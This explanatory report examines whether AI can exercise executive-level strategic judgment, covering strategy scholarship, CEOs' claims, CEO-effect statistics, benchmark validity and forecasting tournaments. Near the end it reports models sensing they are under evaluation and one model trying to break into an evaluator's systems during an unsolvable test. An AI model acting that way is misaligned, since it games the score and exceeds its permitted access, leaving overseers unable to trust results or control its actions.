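# Measuring AI's strategic judgment: can AI make executive-level decisions well?

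## What is strategic judgment, and what is claimed about AI's?

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing goals and committing resources when the aim is partly open, information is incomplete and results come late. Executives need it to decide what a company should attempt, but much of the work around them is routine, meaning it has a clear goal, a known method and a result that someone can check soon after. For example, at a kitchen appliance manufacturer that sells in a dozen countries, an analyst updates the sales forecast for Brazil every month. The analyst knows what to predict, has years of past sales and a standard method to work with, and will see within weeks how far off the forecast was. If the Brazilian business has lost money for three years, the board needs strategic judgment to decide whether to leave the country. The forecast is one input to that decision, and perhaps not the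 most important one.

Business scholars and the heads of AI companies have both discussed whether artificial intelligence could make a decision like the one about Brazil, and make it well. They mostly mean large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write reports and, with suitable software around them, take actions.

Strategy scholars recognise a strategic decision by several features, and leaving Brazil has all of them. Its parts depend on one another: closing the Brazilian warehouse may raise the cost of supplying Argentina, and the money saved only helps if the company has a better use for it. The stakes are high. The commitments span several periods and are only partly reversible, since dealers who lose a supplier find another. Feedback is late and noisy. Three years on, the accounts will reflect the exchange rate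 and rivals' moves as well as the board's choice, and the company can't observe what would have happened had it stayed. There is also no clear precedent, only other firms' exits from other places. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, add that a strategic choice guides later choices, which an exit does far more than one month's forecast.

The line between strategic and routine decisions is not sharp, and how strategic a decision is depends partly on who is making it. A company that had already left twenty countries would have a procedure for leaving, records of what went wrong and a fair idea of the cost, so leaving another would be much more routine.

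### Two ladders

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Felipe Csaszar, Gwendolyn Lee, Peter Zemsky and Todd Zenger, who teach at business schools, introduces a March 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. It starts from the scale engineers use to grade self-driving cars, which runs from driver assistance to full autonomy. That scale mixes what the car can do with how much of the driving people leave to it. For strategy, the paper separates the two. A "causal ladder" ranks the reasoning a task demands, and a "delegation ladder" ranks the authority an organisation gives the machine.

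The causal ladder extends an older one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished reasoning from observed associations, about interventions, and about what would have happened otherwise. On the lowest rung, a strategist asks what will happen if present trends continue. The Brazilian forecast is on this rung because the company can order more stock when it expects growth, even if it doesn't know why sales are growing.

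The next rung up is predicting what a familiar action will cause. The paper's example is the delivery company DoorDash, whose analysts might notice that customers with discount coupons buy more and wrongly conclude that the company should hand out coupons freely. The correlation is real, but coupons change the behaviour of only some customers. The others would have bought anyway, so a narrowly targeted campaign is enough.

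On the third rung, the firm uses experience from elsewhere to work out the effects of actions it has never tried. Apple had done well by designing its own phone chips and reasoned that designing its own laptop chips would work too. On the top rung, the strategist builds a new causal model of the business, as Sam Walton did when he arranged Walmart's stores geographically to solve a supply problem. The strategist cannot use data to settle whether such a model is right, because most of the relevant data will exist only after somebody has paid to launch it.

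The decision to leave Brazil could fall on different rungs of this ladder. If several similar manufacturers have left, the board can estimate the effect from their results, which is second-rung work. If its best comparison is a furniture company's departure from Turkey, it has to judge whether the analogy holds. And if the proposal is to stop making appliances for distant markets and license the designs to local firms instead, the board needs a theory of a company that does not yet exist. Whether AI can decide about market exits therefore depends on the case, even for a single model.

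Csaszar and colleagues think AI is strongest at the bottom of the ladder. They cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in the same issue, in which machine-learning models with long historical records could outperform human decision makers at prediction tasks based on the stock market's reactions to acquisitions. For the third rung they cite Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, who tested eight language models and a group of people at matching business problems with useful analogies. The models rarely missed a valid analogy but often offered spurious ones, while the people overlooked many valid analogies but seldom misapplied one. Csaszar and colleagues call the top rung, framing problems and building theories to solve them, "a distinctly human activity". This was their reading of the field in early 2026, and it is supported by less evidence than the comparisons on the lower rungs. They also hedge much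 of their division of labour with phrases such as "at least for now".

The delegation ladder assumes instead that organisations hand over decisions when they see a record of good performance, and that a machine can build such a record without reasoning the way a strategist does. *Can AI Do Strategy?* repeats a quip attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. It also cites algorithmic trading, where competition moved decisions to machines fairly quickly once an agreed measure showed that the machines did better.

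Decisions can be delegated to AI at four levels. As an analyst, the AI scans, sorts and summarises information, and people make all the decisions. Huxiu's *21世纪最伟大的CEO，会是一个AI吗？* ("Will the greatest CEO of the 21st century be an AI?", 2026) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese company 01.AI, uses an internal system this way, asking it what he should know from some 400 meetings his staff held over the past two days. As an adviser (also called an "associate"), the AI proposes options within a frame set by people. As a bounded operator, it makes recurring decisions on its own within explicit limits, such as changing prices when a competitor does. As an executive, it proposes or carries out large commitments such as acquisitions, new business models or market entry. The AI would be acting as an executive if it decided to leave Brazil, but as an analyst if it only wrote the briefing paper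 for that decision.

On this account, four conditions move an AI up the tiers. The appliance company meets them for the forecast but mostly not for the exit.

| Condition | Updating the forecast | Leaving Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can score performance credibly and repeatedly | Every month, against actual sales | Once, years later, with no view of what staying would have brought |
| The company can limit or reverse a loss | Too much or too little stock for a while | Returning means finding staff, permits and dealers again |
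| People can state the goal without inviting gaming | A small forecast error | Profit, growth elsewhere, reputation and jobs, which directors may weigh differently |
| The organisation can assign responsibility | The planning department answers for the number | The board answers for it, whoever or whatever drew up the proposal |

The paper's main thesis follows from this. AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how deep the reasoning there is, so automated pricing should come well before automated market exits. The paper argues that ways to show a decision was good without waiting years for its outcomes are scarce. One such way is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. In March 2026, the paper found that strategy had no shared benchmarks like those that had pushed progress in mathematics and coding.

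The thesis is a plausible prediction about adoption, but it leaves open how good AI is at anything. If nobody can score a decision, a company might keep people in charge of it even though a model would make it better. The company might also automate another decision because of a score that the model has learned to game. The paper acknowledges this second danger and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It also concedes that trading is an imperfect guide to strategy, where feedback is slower, causes are harder to trace and the objective is vaguer. It leaves open the empirical question of whether AI will advance by learning to reason about causes or by accumulating measured successes of some other kind.

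If the least strategic decisions are the easiest to measure, most of the data on AI's judgment will come from decisions that are more like the forecast than the exit.

### What executives have said

The best-known claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on 17 October 2025 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman said "Shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen supposed that he meant parts of the company, perhaps the finance department. "No, the whole thing," Altman answered, then softened this to "eventually it should get to the whole thing".

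Altman called this a thought experiment. He asks himself what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, which "clearly will happen someday", and uses the answer to plan the organisation. When Cowen asked about a smaller change, when AIs would do 85 percent of the work of running one sizeable division, Altman said "some small single-digit number of years".

Cowen objected that a chief executive has a public role, which is becoming more important. Altman proposed that he might stay on as the public face while the AI did the rest: "Just actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do." He thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" for most things in that narrower job, though he expected society and employees to take much longer to grow comfortable with it. Later, Cowen asked how OpenAI learns about a country such as Saudi Arabia before doing business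 there. Altman said that the company brings in experts, and that he did not expect GPT-6, then still in the future, to have that intangible kind of knowledge. The appliance company would need similar knowledge about Brazil, and Altman's doubt about GPT-6 contrasts with the confidence of his other answers.

By July 2026 Altman's tone had changed. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* quotes him from another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, saying that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions and that people "don't really want an AI CEO". Altman had already said in October that trust would lag behind ability, so on public acceptance this is less of a reversal than the article suggests. What he said about ability changed more. He now said that people are very good at a kind of judgment that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with", and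 that the world may need a new word for it.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, made a looser claim when he told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work is "maybe one of the easier things" for an AI to do "one day". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google's Sundar Pichai says the job of CEO is one of the 'easier things'*, notes that he did not say which parts of the job he meant. The headline also describes AI taking over the job "soon", a word that is not in Pichai's remark. The same article reports other opinions. Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna wrote in 2025 that AI can already do "all our jobs, my own included". In a survey of 500 chief executives by the online learning platform edX, 49 percent thought that AI should automate most or all of their job functions, but this is a view about what should happen and doesn't measure what AI can do. When Jensen Huang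 of the chip maker Nvidia was asked in 2024 whether AI could take his job, he said "absolutely not".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the clearest doubter among them. Benzinga's *Satya Nadella Says Don't Expect Fully AI-Run Companies Anytime Soon* (2025) reports a conversation with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, in which Nadella called the idea of companies run entirely by AI "too far-fetched for me". He said that even a highly automated data centre takes a great many people to build and install. According to Huxiu's fuller account of his answer, he also said that in five or ten years people will look back at an astonishing degree of automation, and that humans will still have been part of it. He is more open to AI as an adviser. In an interview excerpted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism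 Forum, he rejected the idea of an AI member of Microsoft's board but supported using AI to help directors, who meet once a quarter, keep track of a complicated company's affairs.

All of these people run companies that sell AI or the equipment for it, or that use it heavily, and none was reporting the results of a test. Their remarks are useful mainly for showing what is being claimed. They disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Altman was talking about who makes the decisions, while Nadella was talking about whether a company can do without people.

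### Four claims in one

"AI will make executive decisions well" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

It can mean that AI advises well. The model supplies analysis or options about Brazil and the board decides. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions of managers who have the advice with those of similar managers who do not. Grading the briefing paper is not enough, because directors may ignore a good paper or follow a bad one that is well written.

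The claim that AI has strategic judgment can mean that it beats managers on decisions that can be scored, such as forecasts, investments in new ventures or moves in a business simulation, which is a computer model of a company and its market. Interpreting the AI's score requires a baseline, such as the score of a person, a simple rule or chance. A profit of two million dollars in a simulated year is impressive if experienced managers lose money in the same simulation, but poor if a rule such as "never change the price" earns three million. For a human baseline to be fair, the people need the same information as the AI and a real reason to try. Scholars disagree about whether success at prediction, however large, amounts to strategy.

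A third meaning is that AI can run a small business, day after day, with real customers and real money. This requires an agent, a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. An agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Results reflect both the model and the harness, because the same model may lose track of an unpaid supplier in one harness but not in another that stores better notes. This claim needs evidence from a long operating record that includes the times people stepped in to rescue the business. Skyfall AI, a start-up, plans to go further by buying an existing company and giving an AI real authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Revenue is one of the easiest business goals to measure, which fits the thesis of Csaszar and colleagues, but a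 company can also raise it easily by selling at a loss.

Lastly, the sentence can mean that AI directs a large company, which is what Altman meant by "the whole thing". Here the exit from Brazil is one of perhaps a few dozen interdependent decisions in a decade that matter greatly. Even a human chief executive leaves too short a record for anyone to separate skill from luck with much confidence. An AI would need a record of sound choices over years and changing conditions. It would also need to meet Csaszar and colleagues' requirements for the executive tier, which are stress tests, clear liability rules and some way for a board to learn the system's biases and appetite for risk before granting it authority.

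These claims are not quite in order of difficulty. An agent may fail at running a shop because it loses track of orders, but that weakness would matter little in a system that only chose between markets and left the execution to people. An agent could also keep a shop in profit for a year without ever facing a choice whose consequences it could not undo the following week.

### Ability and authority

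None of this settles whether people should let an AI decide, and the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about that question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. Defenders of this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show a machine drives more safely, insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February 2026 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who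 leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman also said he wanted people to keep agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report.

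Amodei's distinction is sound, but running a company fits neither of its categories. Directing a large manufacturer differs from governing a country because shareholders can replace the management and customers can go elsewhere. It also differs from a task with a beginning and an end, and thousands of people who never agreed to the arrangement may live with the results. Altman could therefore wish for an AI chief executive in 2025 and oppose handing society over to AI in 2026 without contradicting himself, though he would have to say whether putting an AI in charge of a company as influential as OpenAI counts as such a handover.

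The two questions can also have different answers in practice, so how much authority companies give to AI is weak evidence, in either direction, of how well it decides. According to Mills, Amodei himself expects people to want to keep many decisions for themselves, including some that an AI would make better. A board might have strong evidence that a model judges markets better than its own members do, and still keep the vote on Brazil because the workers who lose their jobs are owed an explanation from a person. Another board might hand the vote to a model that has merely been persuasive in meetings.

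## Why is strategic judgment hard to measure, in people or machines?

A board deciding whether to trust the judgment of a chief executive or a model would normally start with the track record. A record of strategic decisions is hard to interpret because results come late, nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought, and outcomes depend on luck as well as skill. If an appliance manufacturer leaves Brazil just before the currency collapses, its directors look wise even if none of them foresaw it.

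Over enough decisions, good and bad luck would roughly even out, but a company rarely makes enough strategic decisions for that.

### How many decisions would be enough?

Suppose every major decision were a choice between two options, and an all-knowing auditor revealed right after each one which option was better. Late results and unseen alternatives would then be no problem. A manager without skill would pick the better option 50 percent of the time, and one with modest skill would pick it 60 percent of the time.

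To tell them apart, the board sets a pass mark. It wants an unskilled manager to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing (a "one-sided 5 percent test") and a skilled one to have an 80 percent chance ("80 percent power"). Over n decisions, the share that a manager gets right varies around its long-run value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The pass mark therefore has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above 50 percent and 0.842 standard deviations below 60 percent. Writing p₀ for the unskilled manager's 50 percent and p₁ for the skilled manager's 60 percent, and solving for n, gives

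n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The top of the fraction comes to 0.822 + 0.412, or about 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives roughly 150 decisions. At five major decisions a year, that is some thirty years. The answer depends heavily on how good the skilled manager is:

| Share of decisions the skilled manager gets right | Decisions needed | Years at five a year |
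|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 123 |
| 60% | 153 | 31 |
| 70% | 37 | 7 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 |

So a board can spot brilliance, if it exists, within one person's tenure, but not a modest advantage over chance. After four years and twenty decisions, the manager who is right 60 percent of the time will have got about twelve right, and coin flips would match or beat that score a quarter of the time.

In practice, judgment is usually harder to measure than the formula implies. Comparing two managers takes about 305 decisions from each, because luck affects both records. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but five decisions in one year are made in the same economy and often rest on the same theory of the business. If the results of those five correlate at 0.2, the number needed to assess one manager grows by a factor of 1.8, to about 275 decisions, or fifty-five years. However, each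 decision reveals more than a simple "right" or "wrong" if the manager states probabilities in advance or the board can measure the results in money.

The thirty-year limit doesn't apply to an AI. Researchers can run 150 copies of a model through a business simulation in far less time than a company takes to make one acquisition. The copies don't need to remember each other's games, and the model stays the same throughout, whereas a person who plays twice learns something from the first game. Researchers can also restart the simulation from the same day, once with the company leaving Brazil and once with it staying, and compare the results. Together, these methods remove the delay in feedback, provide the missing comparison, and reduce most of the effect of luck.

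Simulations are less realistic than actual businesses because programmers decided how the customers, dealers and rivals react, so a high score shows skill at working out those programmers' rules. If the simulated dealers return as soon as the company re-enters a country, a model that abandons countries lightly will do well. The simulation also can't reward a new theory of the business that its programmers didn't foresee, and forming new theories is the top rung of Csaszar and colleagues' causal ladder. Running one scenario 150 times measures very precisely how the model does in that scenario, but it is much weaker evidence of general judgment than 150 separate decisions. A claim about general judgment needs many scenarios that differ in ways that matter.

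Invented tasks are common in AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 41 percent of the benchmarks included invented tasks, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

### Do chief executives make a measurable difference?

Because individual records are such weak evidence, researchers can pool thousands of them. Management scholars have done this since 1972 to estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' results that is associated with who is in charge. They first adjust for the year, the industry and the company's long-run level of performance. If results still shift noticeably when one chief executive replaces another, they attribute the shift to the person. Estimates have most often been near 15 percent.

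Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the measured CEO effect could be chance. He studied about 1,400 large American companies from 1993 to 2012, measuring performance by return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns). The usual method gave a CEO effect of 17.7 percent. He then replaced the returns with random numbers that had the same overall average and spread, leaving the names and dates unchanged. Although no chief executive could have influenced these numbers, the method still gave an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent over 100 trials. After allowing for this, Fitza estimated that the part clearly distinguishable from chance was between 3.9 and 5.0 percent.

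The method finds an effect even in random numbers because it fits a separate average to each chief executive, and averages of a few years of random numbers rarely match. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years. The method therefore had 2,228 more averages to fit than if each company had kept one chief executive. Fitting that many extra averages to random numbers should account for 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or about 11 percent, and they found 11.0 percent.

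Quigley and Graffin accepted the calculations but argued that subtracting the full random-data figure removes too much. Random data are all noise, whereas in real data the industry and the company explain much of the variation, which leaves less noise for the chief executives' averages to absorb. A standard correction for the number of fitted averages left a CEO effect of 13.0 percent in the real data and zero in the random data. They then used multilevel modelling, a technique for data with a nested structure (here, years within chief executives' tenures, tenures within companies and companies within industries). It gave a CEO effect of 21.8 percent for the real data and 0.1 percent for the random data.

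This answers the charge of a statistical artefact well, but it is less convincing on luck, as Quigley and Graffin partly concede. Fitza's random numbers change every year, whereas some real luck lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure. A chief executive may inherit a product that a predecessor developed or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, a recall. Quigley and Graffin expect such events to cancel out over many people. They would in an average, but the CEO effect is a share of variance, and luck unrelated to skill makes chief executives' results vary more whether it helps or hurts them. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that his conclusion still holds with the more advanced methods under more realistic assumptions about how chance works. Quigley and colleagues (2021) still described growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large and that it differs between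 countries.

Estimates from nearly the same data thus range from about 4 to 22 percent. The higher ones are statistically sounder, but they include an unknown amount of long-lasting luck. They also cover everything a chief executive does, including hiring and negotiating, so they are not estimates of strategic judgment. They don't help a board much in judging a particular person, either. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *'Good luck' has more impact on company performance than CEO's ability*, Fitza found an average tenure of about four years, too short for lucky and unlucky events to even out.

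### Grading the outcome or the reasoning

Outcome grading scores a decision by its results, such as profit or market share. A tester who can't wait for those results can grade the reasoning instead. This is called process grading, and it scores how the decision-maker used the information available at the time. Experts usually assign the score with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

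Outcome grading tends to reward lucky gambles and punish sound decisions that turned out badly. People make this mistake even when they can see that luck played a part. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but a pre-registered replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found outcome bias. An expert who grades a past decision to leave a country should therefore not know how the exit went.

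One great advantage of outcome grading, when there are enough decisions, is that nobody can earn a good result by writing well. Process grading, by contrast, tends to reward whatever looks like good judgment. A rubric for the Brazilian paper might give points for discussing the exchange rate, the dealers, the cost of supplying Argentina and the workers. Someone who knows what such papers contain can collect every point and still recommend the wrong option. Experts may also mark down a plan for departing from what their profession teaches, even if it would have worked. Both errors probably favour language models, which have learned from a vast amount of business writing and imitate it fluently.

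Agreement among experts doesn't show that a rubric measures good judgment, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes. A better check is to have experts score the reasoning without knowing the results, then see whether higher scores went with better results over many cases. This is slow, but without it the rubric rests on the experts' opinion of what good strategy looks like.

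### What does a score measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the kinds of evidence for it in tests of AI agents. The tasks should cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to score. A carefully built test of strategic judgment that contained only pricing decisions would still not meet this requirement. Scores should also correlate with an outside measure of the ability, such as how well real companies fared, and with scores on tests of similar abilities. They should correlate only weakly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

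A steady score doesn't show that a test measures strategic judgment well. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it should cover.

Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, so it may not describe the agent tests of 2026 well.

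*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. A "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the labels hardly distinguished the benchmarks. One test of social bias ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations where the right answer is that one cannot tell, and a model may get them wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. A business test could have the same problem. Models might, for example, lose money because they misread a long instruction rather than because they judge the market badly.

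*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a similar question for "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work or for tasks that take many steps with tools. On a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied, four of them economic. Across these configurations, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. By a rule Zhu had set in advance, one general factor was enough to describe the scores, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

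A second test gave a partly different result. Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. With the linear methods that fitted best, three factors predicted the scores slightly better than one, but with another family of methods, one factor did better. The same three factors also improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks, so the scores reflect more than one ability but show no clear sign of a distinct economic one.

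The general factor partly reflects progress over time, since release date accounted for about half of its variation. When newer models are better at everything, any two abilities will correlate across old and new models, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. Adjusting for release date lowered the general factor's share of the common variation by about 15 percentage points, from 74.5 percent, so release date explains some of the pattern but far from all of it.

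These benchmarks don't establish that strategic judgment is just general ability, because none of them tested strategic judgment, and Desai and colleagues left out all multi-turn tasks. But anyone presenting a new test of judgment should show that it predicts something a general ability score does not. Otherwise, rising scores may only reflect the greater general ability of newer models.

### When the test-taker is a language model

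One further problem with language models is that they may have seen the answers during training, which is called data leakage or contamination. For example, a tester might ask what the board of a real manufacturer that left Brazil in 2019 should have done, but the model may have learned how the exit went from years of press coverage and annual reports. Changing the company's name helps only if the remaining details don't identify it. Bean and colleagues warn that training on related material, not just the exact questions, can spoil a test, and they advise test makers to check for leakage and keep some questions private. For business decisions, the safest method is to use events that happen after the model's training ended, but then the tester again has to wait for the results.

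Many tests also use a second language model as the judge, because an AI can produce long strategy papers faster than experts can read them. Bean and colleagues found that 17 percent of the benchmarks they sampled did so at least in part. Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks with a language-model judge from all others. They found that sharing that kind of judge predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models, while measuring the same concept did not. A model that scores well on several of these strategy tests may therefore just be good at writing what language-model judges score highly. Comparing the judge's marks with experts' marks on a sample of papers gives some protection, but it can't correct an error that the experts share.

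Only 32.4 percent of the benchmarks in the review included any comparison with people. The value of such a comparison depends on who took part. Results from students who spend twenty minutes on an unfamiliar industry for a small fee reveal little about how executives who know that industry would perform. A comparison also favors the model if it can try ten times and submit its best attempt while a person tries only once.

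A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, cites it as reporting that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

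A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which looked at the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction.

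These were mainly safety tests, where a model that suspects a test has a motive to behave well. In a business simulation, such a model might play more recklessly because it believes the money is not real, or more cautiously because it expects someone to read the log. Either would make its score a weaker predictor of how it would handle a real company's money.

Finally, scores become training targets. Bean and colleagues describe how this happens without cheating: once a benchmark matters, developers keep the techniques that raise its score, and over time those techniques fit the test more closely than the ability it is meant to measure. Simulated businesses are especially vulnerable to this, because a simulation that can be run thousands of times for testing can also be used for training.

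Models may also try to get a high score without doing the task. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but if it had succeeded, the score might have shown an ability that the model never used.

### A checklist for any test of judgment

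1. Was the task strategic, or was it routine work in a business setting?
2. How many different situations does the score cover, leaving out repeated runs of the same one, and how large is the margin of error?
3. If the score comes from outcomes, how much of it could be luck? If it comes from a rubric, has anyone shown that high marks go with good results?
4. Could the model have learned the answers, or how the story ended, during training?
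5. If a language model did the grading, how closely did it agree with experts who didn't know which answers came from an AI?
6. Who were the people in the comparison, did they have the same information and a reason to try, and how would a simple rule have done?
7. Could the model tell that it was in a test, and did anyone measure what difference that made?
8. Could its developers have trained it on this test or on a close copy?
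9. Does the score predict anything outside the test that a general ability score does not?

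## How well does AI forecast, compared with the best people?

Researchers can score forecasting better than any other part of judgment, because they can compare the stated probability with what happened and do not have to grade the reasoning. If the question is about next month, a model cannot have learned the answer in training. One season of a forecasting tournament can also have a hundred questions, while a chief executive who makes five major decisions a year would take twenty years to make that many.

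Forecasts cover only part of what the appliance manufacturer's board needs to know about Brazil, such as whether the currency will fall 10% by June or whether the government will raise import duties. But if the board is badly wrong about these things, it will make a good decision only by luck.

### Keeping score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

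A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. For example, if she believes the chance is 70 percent, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70 percent and 0.30 if she states 100 percent.

A Brier score means little to someone who doesn't know the questions, because anyone can get close to zero by saying "2 percent" about events that nobody expects. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, therefore uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster of average accuracy gets 0. When only two sides compete, Metaculus calls it a head-to-head score and calculates it as 100 × ln(a/b), where a is the probability that one side gave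 to what happened and b is the probability its rival gave. If the bots said 60 percent and the people 66 percent, the bots score −9.5. The logarithm penalizes false certainty heavily, so a side that said 1 percent when its rival said 50 percent scores −391 on that question.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark. At the time, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only about as well as the median of the public's forecasts.

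Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a price or crowd forecast already exists.

The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecast's Brier score. For a market question, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how forecasters in general did on them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructed the calculation from the benchmark's public code and data. By August 2026, 57 of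 the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On these, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market price had 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. ForecastBench then converts adjusted scores to a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores roughly 50.

In early July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published a post titled *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FRI responded two weeks later with its own results, under the more cautious title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

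"Parity" here means that FRI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about four times in ten if the two were equally accurate. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too weak to detect. FRI wrote that the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead.

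Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing constantly improving AI systems with how people performed in 2024. Those people had also worked largely alone and revised their answers little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. Earlier randomised research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

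FRI had already conceded part of this, warning in its post that the statistical link to 2024 grows less reliable over time. The comparison also favours the human forecasters because it sets one AI's forecast against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. A reader pointed this out under an earlier FRI post, *How well can large language models predict the future*. That advantage has shrunk now that the leading AI systems also pool several models.

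The old baseline matters most if superforecasters' edge over the market has changed since 2024, and a little recent evidence suggests it hasn't. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Their lead was 0.015, close to the 0.017 of 2024. However, races on the same night tend to swing together, the scoring assumed a result in Alaska, where the race was still undecided, and the comparison included no AI. FRI promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide stronger evidence, but it had published no results from one by early December.

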